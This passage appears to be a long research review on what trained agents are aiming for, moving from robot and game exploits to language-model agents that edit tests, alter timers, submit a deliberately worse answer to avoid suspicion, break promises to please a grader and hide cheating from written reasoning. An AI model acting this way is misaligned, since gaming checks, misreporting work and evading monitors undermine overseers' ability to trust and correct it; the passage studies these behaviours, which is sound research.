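The policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, so it didn't have to discover any strange behaviour. The judge's training data lacked examples of this kind of mistake, and *CriticHack* recommends adding videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Optimisation can therefore find a model's errors among ordinary behaviours as well as unusual ones.

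The effect also carried over to a physical robot. Before training, the policy failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. After training in simulation on Robometer's score, it did so in 24.2%, while real success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Policies trained on the true result opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials and succeeded in 20.0%.

### What the paired records leave open about aims

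The Atari curves show when the score and the predicted reward diverged during training, which the story of the hovering hand could not show. But the training algorithm worked to increase predicted reward, so its rise shows what training favoured, not what the agents represented. The agents did not receive the reward model's output as an input. Although the reward model was frozen, the agents' policies were still being trained.

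Ha and Schmidhuber tested frozen controllers in the real game. One that survived 2,060 steps in the simulated game survived only 196 in the real one, so it did not reliably keep real survival high. It may still have been trying to survive but acting on false expectations. In the real game, the controller still received the prediction network's internal state. If it relied on the network's mistaken forecast that a certain movement would extinguish a fireball, it would have died quickly even if it was trying to survive. The CoinRun agent's behaviour was easier to interpret because it still ran and jumped competently after the coin had moved.

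A high success rate doesn't necessarily show what a policy has learned. *CriticHack* also describes a task in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a similar cube alone. The original policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. When the wrong cube was in that position, training on Robometer's score raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised the success rate above 80%. A policy that always takes the cube in the second position would do well in that arrangement without distinguishing the cubes. Swapping the cubes again after training would show whether the trained policy distinguishes them.

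## Which quantities does an exploit rule out as the agent's target?

An exploit looks like a ready-made version of the swapped-cubes test, because it separates quantities that went together in training. In the tomato garden, the bucket made tomatoes look watered whether or not they were, and the agent learned to use it. This suggests that the agent was not tracking watered tomatoes.

The argument is that the agent's behaviour followed the measured outcome when it differed from the actual one, so the behaviour did not track the actual outcome. This rules out the actual outcome as the target but leaves every other quantity that rose during the exploit. The argument also assumes that the agent had information that distinguished the two outcomes and that it could have achieved the actual one. If it lacked the information, it may have been mistaken, and if it lacked the ability, it may have done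 the best it could.

### Mistaken agents and incapable ones

The tomato agent may have been mistaken about the state of the plants, because the bucket also distorted the agent's own view. A gardener who wanted healthy plants and trusted that view would see nothing left to do. The controllers that survived in the learned copy of Doom and died in the real game may also have acted on false forecasts from the prediction network.

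The Lego arm had better information, since its inputs included the brick's orientation, which distinguishes a flipped brick from a lifted one. But there is no evidence in the record that the arm could already lift a brick when it began flipping them. Metoyer's agents probably couldn't reach their goal either, since most of those that could reset their own needs never learned to.

Lack of ability weakens the inference from an exploit to the agent's target less than lack of information does. A robot hand that is trying to hold an object but can't should fumble at it. If the hand moves in front of the camera instead, inability explains why it isn't holding the object, but not why it went there. But an agent that can't distinguish holding the object from appearing to hold it will behave the same way whichever is its target.

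Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. Seeing an exploit multiplies the odds that the agent tracks the measured outcome, and not the actual one, by

P(exploit | agent tracks the measured outcome) / P(exploit | agent tracks the actual outcome).

The percentages below are invented.

| The agent is | Chance of the exploit if it tracks the measured outcome | Chance if it tracks the actual outcome | Odds multiplied by |
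|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and able | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| Informed but unable | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Uninformed | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Someone who started with even odds would move to 45 to 1 if the agent were informed and able, but would stay at even odds if it were uninformed.

Even the strongest of these results is consistent with an agent that gives the real outcome some weight. Suppose a policy assigns a value of 1 to appearing to grasp an object and an extra 0.5 to actually holding it. If its real attempts succeed 30% of the time, each is worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 on average. A false grasp that convinces raters 80% of the time is worth 0.8, so the policy makes the hand hover instead. If practice raised its success rate to 60%, real attempts would be worth 0.9 and it would grasp the object. The exploit does rule out a policy that puts the real grasp first.

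### Found by chance or taken on sight

Most of the documented exploits developed by trial and error during training, as lamp-sliding would in the heating controller. In the earlier example, honest attempts earned an average reward of 0.3 and false grasps earned 0.8. One simple training rule multiplies each behaviour's share of attempts by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Under this rule, the odds of a false grasp grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, with every update. If the hand at first makes false grasps in 1% of attempts, by accidentally drifting in front of the camera, they make up 60% of attempts after 10 updates and more than 99% after 20.

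The calculation contains no camera, no rater and no wish to please a rater, although anyone who first watched the hand after the twentieth update would see a polished trick that almost never varied. *DQN agent in toy control problem* makes a similar point about a small grid with a camera and a hole, where even a tabular learner, which just stores a value for each situation and action, could learn to block the camera's view.

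An exploit that developed in this way shows what training favoured. To find out how an already formed policy generalises, researchers have to observe its first response to the opportunity, before it has earned any reward for taking it. Freezing the policy before then guarantees that this reward hasn't shaped its behaviour. *Two notions of a goal* explains that an agent that is still learning changes its dispositions as it acts on them, and that these changes stop when training ends.

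The tomato experiment came close to such a test, because Opryshko and colleagues added the bucket only after the agents had trained without it. If an agent had headed straight for the bucket in its first episode with it, that would have been evidence about the policy the agent already had. But the agents kept training, and the published result is that they learned to exploit the bucket.

Exploits on first encounter also need careful interpretation. An agent wandering around a small garden will sometimes step on a new bucket by chance, so the rate has to exceed that of unguided movement. Even with frozen parameters, a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs could learn within one episode that a trick yields reward, and repeat it.

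### What is left for the robot hand

If the robot hand's policy could perceive the gap between hand and object, and could have closed the fingers, the case rules out a policy that put holding the object first. OpenAI doesn't report whether either condition held. Either way, the case doesn't rule out the candidates that rose together in training: the image of a grasp, the rater's approval, the reward model's output, the reward number, and a fixed habit of putting the hand in that place.

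Christiano and colleagues separated learning the goal from learning the behaviour, so the rater's approval and the reward model's output are different candidates for the agent's target. A new rater might disapprove of hovering while the old, unretrained reward model still scores it highly.

Nobody is known to have tested the hand with its training stopped. Such a test could change one link in the chain at a time. The predictions below assume that the policy can detect each change, that the reward model scores the positions of the hand and object, and that the reward model stays the same.

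| What the policy tracks | Camera moved to the side | Camera covered | New rater, who wants the hand kept clear | Reward fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object held | Tries to grasp | Tries to grasp | Tries to grasp | Tries to grasp |
| Image of a grasp | Moves to the new line of sight | No preferred place | Stays | Stays |
| Rater's approval | Moves to the new line of sight | No preferred place | Moves clear | Stays |
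| Reward model's output | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Reward number | Stays | Stays | Stays | No preferred place |
| Habit of place | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A policy that tracks the reward model's output is predicted to behave the same as one that follows the habit. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to substitute a reward model that scored some other pose highest, and somehow give the policy information about the change. If the reward model scored camera images instead of positions, moving or covering the camera would also affect policies that track the model's output or the reward.

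The hard part is making sure that the change in a test reaches the policy's observations. A frozen policy is a rule π(a | o), which gives the probability of each action a for an observation o. If a test changes something in the room but leaves o the same, those probabilities stay the same, whatever the policy tracks. If the grasping policy received only positions and velocities, like the other simulated robots, it would have kept hovering in the same place in all four tests. A researcher who attributed this to habit would be overlooking the policy's lack of information about the changes.

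A useful test has to change something the policy receives. If the experimenter moved the object, for instance, a policy that always sent the hand to one region would still send it there, while a policy that had learned to place the hand between the object and the camera's usual position would move it to the new line between them. Even if the hand moved to the new line, the policy might have learned a geometric rule relating two positions, without representing a camera at one of them.

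Experimenters can tell an agent that can read that the reward no longer depends on the rater, but they can't do this with a policy that receives only joint angles.

### The test with the moved coin

Researchers have run a frozen-policy test in CoinRun, and it comes closer to meeting both conditions than the fooled-sensor cases do. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent saw the screen, so the coin was in its observation. The coin was always in an accessible place, and the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles well. It had no memory and chose each move from the current image, so it couldn't learn during an episode that coins had moved.

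Such an agent can often get the coin without seeking it. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The coin often lies on the route, though, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The extra 3.63 percentage points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

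If the agent wasn't following the coin, it could have been following the wall at the end of the level or going right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going.

The training algorithm also included a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates peaked just before the agent passed the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, they did not clearly differ depending on whether a coin was present. So the critic assigned high value to the wall while the policy moved the agent right, although both were trained on the same rewards and shared most of their network. The goal inferred from this agent's network would therefore depend on whether one examined the critic or the policy.

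The permeable wall result, 114 out of 114, is weaker evidence than it looks. In training, the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to stop there or turn back. A policy that tracked the wall might have run through it because it had not learned to do either. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour, and aim only to show that a plausible substitute for the intended goal exists.

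In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, since the goal was both yellow and a line.

Another agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When researchers scattered the cheese over a region around that corner during training, the corner no longer predicted reward perfectly, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent's behaviour can therefore follow a quantity that predicted reward less reliably than the cheese did, so a researcher can't identify the target just by finding the quantity that correlated most closely with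 reward.

None of these experiments fooled a sensor, because the coin on the screen always stood for a real coin in the game. The closest case was accidental and involved an agent that earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which represented the keys it already had. In those episodes its behaviour followed pictures of keys, whether or not there was a key to collect.

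### Does reward become the target?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner proposes a test for whether an agent's target is the reward number. The agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. The test depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent could pass without explicitly representing reward.

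Turner expects that trained agents generally won't pass, and gives the example of an AI that puts trash in a can while a person rewards it by pressing a button. While the AI works, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and movements, so the updates strengthen computations about those things. The AI may later discover that the button delivers reward, but training has never reinforced pursuing the button, so the discovery alone gives it no reason to seize it. Turner adds that blue walls would also accompany every success in a blue room, and nobody expects the AI to come to value them.

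Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest reward, which seems to contradict this, but Turner replies that the proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world. Value iteration, the method used for Camera Dropbox, would produce a policy of travelling to the other side of the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. A person who has never tried the drug has no such urge, and a learner that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

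In a later note, Turner limits the essay to methods such as policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. Turner also says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways the essay doesn't analyse.

The best objections to the essay are in the discussion under it. Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from human preferences, argues that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should select for this behavior over time. Steve Byrnes replies that if early rewards coincide with completed tasks, the agent may come to want completed tasks, reward, or both, and that it is hard to predict which.

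Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible where task and reward agree almost perfectly, but less plausible where there are always small gaps between them. For example, an agent trained on human feedback could almost always get slightly more reward by working out what would please the rater. Byrnes accepts that this creates pressure, but says that other features of training, such as penalties that favour some policies over others, could outweigh a slightly higher reward.

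Finnveden's argument applies to the robot hand only if its policy could reason about raters. A policy that receives only positions can't try to please them.

### The number and the camera

In a 2022 paper, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would investigate where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which chooses actions to maximise it.

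So far, the agent's rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number its camera saw, so it can't tell from experience which of them the reward depends on. To find out, it puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera, and it receives the reward written on the paper. This rules out the theory that reward matches the number on the box, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says that advanced agents "will have to question how their rewards depend on their actions".

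Here the agent runs the researcher's test itself, breaking a correlation to learn which of two quantities its reward follows. The answer depends on how people have connected the equipment. If a cable had carried the number straight from the box, the paper would not have changed the reward, and the agent would have had evidence that its reward follows the box's number.

Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, sets out six assumptions. Four of them lead to the experiment:

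1. The agent forms theories about its environment at least as well as a person does, including theories about the source of its reward.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the theory that reward depends on the signal.
4. The experiment is possible, and cheap under either theory.

The other two are that an agent with many possible actions can probably do anything that nobody can show to be impossible, and that it would probably beat weaker opponents. They extend the argument from tampering to human extinction, and don't bear on what the agent tracks.

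Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the agent's bias, the reward it gives up, and the number of steps left afterwards. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and a paper marked 1 would yield 1 per step if the camera theory is true. The experiment takes five steps that could have gone to honest work, so the agent gives up 2.5. An agent that gives the camera theory probability p and has N steps left afterwards expects to gain p × 0.5 × N, so the experiment is worthwhile when N is greater than 5/p. The agent therefore needs more than 10 remaining steps if p is one half, and more than 5,000 if p is one in a thousand.

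Cohen gives examples of agents to which the argument doesn't apply. An agent that has seen only chessboards might be strongly biased towards the theory that reward comes from winning at chess. An agent that cares only about the near future has too little time to benefit from what it learns. And if an agent has stopped learning, the experiment can't change its theory, so the argument doesn't apply to frozen policies.

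A critic replying to Cohen's post describes a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because he also knows they would redirect his goals. An advanced agent might likewise understand the camera theory perfectly and choose not to test it. Another person might play a video game for the highest score because they like the game, without caring about reward itself.

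Cohen replies with an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar games, with 50 attempts at each. It can't do well unless it treats reward as evidence of what counts as success and then pursues whatever produces reward. Cohen thinks the agent's deeper motive makes no difference. If Edward Snowden tried to walk into the White House, people could predict his arrest without knowing why he went.

The reply works for games in which reward is the only guide to success. It works less well against the example of the monk, whose motive stops him from trying. Cohen also concedes that a chess program could earn superhuman reward just by trying to win at chess. The remaining disagreement is about agents that already have their own goals when they come to understand their reward. The older exploits can't settle it, because there is no evidence that the robot hand or Sims's swimmers ever had a theory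 of where their rewards came from.

### What is the frog snapping at?

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about a similar problem in animals. A frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Its target could be flies, food, small dark moving things, or patterns on its retinas. In a pond these occur together, much as the coin and the end of the level did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which what an internal state represents depends on what natural selection or learning selected it for. Jerry Fodor objected that if flies and small dark moving things always coincide, selection favours snapping at both equally. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting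 dark specks and swallowing food both helped frogs survive.

Fred Dretske discussed a natural example of a fooled sensor. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the low-oxygen sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and Dretske found no fact that settled which function they have. He then suggested that a creature represents a distant thing, such as low oxygen, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. If it can, no fixed list of nearby signals would cover everything its internal state responds to.

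Ruth Millikan holds that a state represents whatever had to be true for it to benefit the systems that used it. Frogs gained from snapping only when there was food where they snapped, so the state that triggers the snap represents food. Karen Neander holds that a state represents what it was selected to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so the same state represents something small, dark and moving. When a frog snaps at a dark pellet, it makes an error by Millikan's criterion but not by Neander's.

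The same criteria apply to a robot that learned, under accurate rewards, to lift whenever its camera showed closed fingers around an object. After training, someone holds a photograph of such a grip in front of the lens, and the robot lifts its empty gripper. On Millikan's criterion, the robot wrongly represented that it was holding an object, because lifting had earned a reward only when it was. On Neander's, it correctly represented a certain visible shape. On Dretske's, what it represented depends on whether it could also have learned to detect a held object by touch or weight.

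The 2017 hand differs because its false grasps earned reward during training. By Millikan's standard, hovering was not a mistake about grasping, because the behaviour earned reward by convincing the rater and did not require a held object. By Neander's standard, whatever state guided the hand represented the inputs that triggered it, perhaps a relation between two positions. Both answers assume that the network contained a representation, which the theories treat as a separate question. Philosophers also do not agree on a criterion. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that no proposed solution to the frog problem is convincing.

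Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan is in effect a test on a policy that has stopped learning. He imagines the kimu, creatures that enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to find it. The trait spread only because the climb happens to take them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents a place free of snorf, and she accepts that result. Pietroski suggests planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The kimu would walk eagerly towards it, just as the CoinRun agent runs past the coin.

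## What do language-model agents that alter their own scoring add?

Researchers can ask a language model what it is aiming for, which they can't do with a frog or the CoinRun agent. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. Given tools for reading files and running programs, a language model can work as an agent that writes software, and another program usually scores its work.

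That scoring program has the same role as the camera that watched the robot hand. It may time the agent's program, run tests that compare its outputs with the correct ones, or check an answer against a stored copy. The robot hand could change only what was in the camera's view, but a software agent often runs on the same machine as the scoring program, so it may be able to change the timer or the tests, or read the stored answer.

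Some of these shortcuts leave every reading accurate. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a task from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that the evaluation organisation METR uses to test AI models. The agent has to speed up a script that trains a language model. Its score depends on the script's running time, and the result is valid only if the trained parameters nearly match those of a reference model. An agent can skip the training and copy the reference model, so that the script finishes quickly and the parameters match. The fault lies in the scoring formula, as with the flipped Lego brick. An agent that instead alters the timer does fool a sensor, because the script is as slow as before.

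### Altered timers and skipped checks

METR reported such behaviour in June 2025 as part of a study of reward hacking, its term for getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that models in METR's tests, including OpenAI's o3, even replaced the function that tells the time, which tricked the scoring program. On the training-script task, METR found reward hacking in almost every run. A replication used this task because it was the easiest to exploit, so the rate of reward hacking on it is weak evidence about other tasks. In the replication, a second language model, acting as judge, marked all ten of o3's attempts as cheating.

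METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the systems cheated even though they were "aware that this cheating behavior is not in line with user intentions".

A few months earlier, in February 2025, Sakana AI had published results that depended partly on an exploit. The company had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write faster versions of small programs for graphics chips. It reported speeding up 186 of 250 tasks by a median factor of 1.52, and some operations by a factor of 50 or more. Outsiders who checked could not confirm the speed-ups. According to Import AI (2025), one Twitter user who examined some of the programs noticed a flaw in the evaluation code.

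Sakana AI then issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), admitting that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring code and so had sometimes bypassed the correctness check. Without that check, a program that skips the work can beat any program that does it. Feldt's evolved brake programs similarly scored perfectly once an invalid number got past the penalties. An extreme figure such as 50 is especially vulnerable because it depends on one result being right, while a few false results would hardly change a median over 186 tasks.

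The correction doesn't show that the language model understood the flaw. Evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so it would also have kept a program that escaped the check by luck.

The same uncertainty affects systems that rewrite their own supporting code, including the code that runs, scores and records each new version. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to inspect published runs of five such systems. The reported share of iterations with tampering ranged from 18.3% for a system called AFlow to 84.6% for one called ADAS. The paper's broad definition of tampering covers changes that falsify a score, break access rules or mislabel where a result came from, and it doesn't refer to intent.

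The higher rates may include many false alarms. In tests with planted examples, the inspecting model flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. If these errors are independent, an iteration with ten harmless edits has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm.

### When the agent can tell the difference

The robot hand's policy may have been unable to distinguish a real grasp from an apparent one. Language-model agents can often read both the purpose of a task and the code that scores it, and in some experiments the two obviously conflict.

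Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might imply that a function should return 2 while a test required 3. They told the agents to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so any pass counted as cheating.

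On problems from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Sometimes the agents edited the tests. Other times they wrote code that detected the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it, or code that made every comparison evaluate as equal. It is hard to explain code that gives correct answers everywhere except on the faulty test unless the model had registered, in some form, that the test and the description disagreed.

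The agents could not pass these tests honestly, but that doesn't explain why they disguised their failure and submitted it instead of taking the other option the instructions gave them.

These results also come closer than the tomato garden to testing how an agent behaves when it first encounters an exploit. The score did not change the model's parameters, so the agents had not learned the exploit from reward on that task. They did get up to ten submissions with feedback, but across the models tested, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on the contradictory tests only from 33% to 38%. Earlier training is harder to rule out as a cause. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that a model that cheats successfully during training earns reward for it, which makes cheating more likely in later versions.

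By 2026, system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, described agents that considered who might inspect their scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A policy that only maximised its measured score would not have given up some of that score to make the result believable.

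### Score, habit or instruction?

An agent that knows a test is wrong may still try to pass it for any of several reasons. It may be pursuing the score, meaning that it represents how a grader will judge its work and chooses actions to win a good judgement. It may have a habit of passing tests because passing usually earned reward in training, just as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. Or it may think the user is asking it to make the tests pass, which is an understandable reading because programmers often treat a set of tests as the definition of finished work.

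These explanations predict different responses when researchers change one thing and leave the rest of the task alone.

| Explanation | Clearer instructions that the tests don't come first | New belief that the grader wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of score | Changes if the wording seems to reveal how grading works | Changes |
| Habit of passing tests | Little change | Little change |
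| Reading of the task | Stops cheating | Little change, unless the agent infers that the user wants it too |

Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions for short problems with contradictory tests. With the loosest instructions, agents had to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, and GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. Both still cheated that often when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests, so that requirement alone did not explain the cheating. With the strictest instructions, agents were supposed to stop and explain any flaw, and the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

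GPT-5's result on the short problems looks like a misreading that clear instructions corrected, but an agent pursuing the score would also have reason to obey the strict instructions, since they hint at what a grader would approve of. Strict instructions had much less effect on the larger software projects, where they reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting the agents submit a message asking for human help, which ended the task at once, had a bigger effect there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on having no recognised way to finish except by passing. These models may have a habit of bringing tasks to an accepted end, but they could also have been pursuing the score if they thought a request for help would count as success.

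METR had less success with instructions. In a table that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original wording, 80% when the models were asked not to cheat, 70% when they were asked not to reward hack, and 95% when they were asked to use methods the designer had likely intended. All these rates are multiples of 5%, so they may come from as few as 20 runs each, and the differences could be chance. Still, the high rates count against the idea that the models cheated only because nobody had told them not to.

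In the replication with o3, telling the model that it had to train its own model and couldn't copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced cheating from all ten runs to three. If o3 had cheated because it misunderstood the task, the instruction to train its own model should have reduced the cheating. A model pursuing a high score had more reason to respond to the warning.

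That is suggestive, although the warning may have worked only because it sounded more serious. The author then rewrote the task as an informal request from a colleague about to go to lunch, and the cheating returned. If o3 took the request to be real, it was cheating with no obvious grader. The author suspected, however, that o3 recognised the story as invented.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

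An agent can infer from its instructions what a user wants and, indirectly, what a grader might reward. Højmark and colleagues tried to separate the two by training copies of a model on invented documents. This method revealed o3's growing preference for the grader's coding style. They also used it to study a choice between honesty and finishing a task.

In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can complete the programming task only by using that tool. The researchers tested two copies each of an early and a late snapshot of o3, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. One copy of each snapshot had learned from its documents that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

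| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second, while the early snapshot's were about twice as high.

A fixed habit of passing tests would have produced similar rates in both conditions, since the task was the same. A model trying to serve its developers would have broken its promise less often when the leadership wanted honesty, but that is the condition in which the late snapshot broke it 87% of the time. The result is therefore better explained by the model pursuing the grader's judgement, at least for this snapshot on this kind of task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

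This argument depends on the parties having opposed preferences. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models tended to assume that the others agreed. A model that wrote code in the grader's style might then have been trying to please the user. Højmark and colleagues also compared pairs of parties that did not include the grader, such as users and the leadership. In the coding-style tests, the gaps for those pairs changed comparatively little during training, so the later snapshots had not merely become more responsive to documents about authority.

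The documents may also have influenced the result in other ways. Both sets lowered the early snapshot's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they focused on honesty and keeping promises. Training on them may have changed the models in further ways. The trend also comes from a single training run of one model family.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests. The second may have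 learned mostly a habit, although documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership were a poorer fit for a Chinese model.

An agent can act on a belief about its grader even when the belief is false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. The agents had worked hard to fool a program they thought would read their records, but OpenAI was not using such a program.

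Saying that a model pursues its grader's judgement does not explain why it does so. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or wants it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Both kinds of model would behave the same way in the promise test.

### Can written reasoning settle the matter?

The late o3 snapshot sometimes gave its reasons in writing. In one transcript, it wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader runs tests and would fail an honest answer. It decided to make the promise and break it, a plan it called "explicit deception". This is much better evidence of an aim than a hovering hand, because the model named both standards and chose between them. However, the researchers selected this example, and they warn that written reasoning often doesn't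 clearly match the action that follows.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Every model the institute examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. In some cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

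Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often presented it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. This is hard to square with METR's 2025 conclusion that the systems knew users would object, but the tasks and models were different, and AISI's definition of cheating includes actions that a model might honestly think are allowed.

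A model's admission, when questioned, that its action was wrong is also limited evidence. It shows that the model can classify the action, but not that the classification played any part when the model acted, and the question itself may suggest the answer.

In a separate 2025 study, METR gave models clues to otherwise infeasible questions. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always revealed that it had done so. It would therefore be surprising if a model used a complicated exploit without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but a model may be able to carry out a simple one without writing anything about it. Written reasoning may not stay this revealing. AISI cites its earlier research arguing that people may become less able to oversee models over time.

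A model's motives can also be hard to infer when it writes a great deal about grading. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as its training went on. But a comment published with the paper says that such a model wonders what its testers want it to think they want, and that reasoning of this kind "permits nearly any interpretation". Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. A loyal assistant would have done the same, so only the model's written reasoning suggested a different motive.

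Researchers have therefore also begun to look inside the models. According to the system cards that Højmark and colleagues summarise, a monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader. When it suppressed that representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

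The intervention provides evidence, missing from the older cases, that the agent has a representation of the grader that affects what it does. The fall in reward is ambiguous by itself, since interfering with a network can also damage abilities unrelated to grading. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing that representation reduced cheating without making honest work worse.
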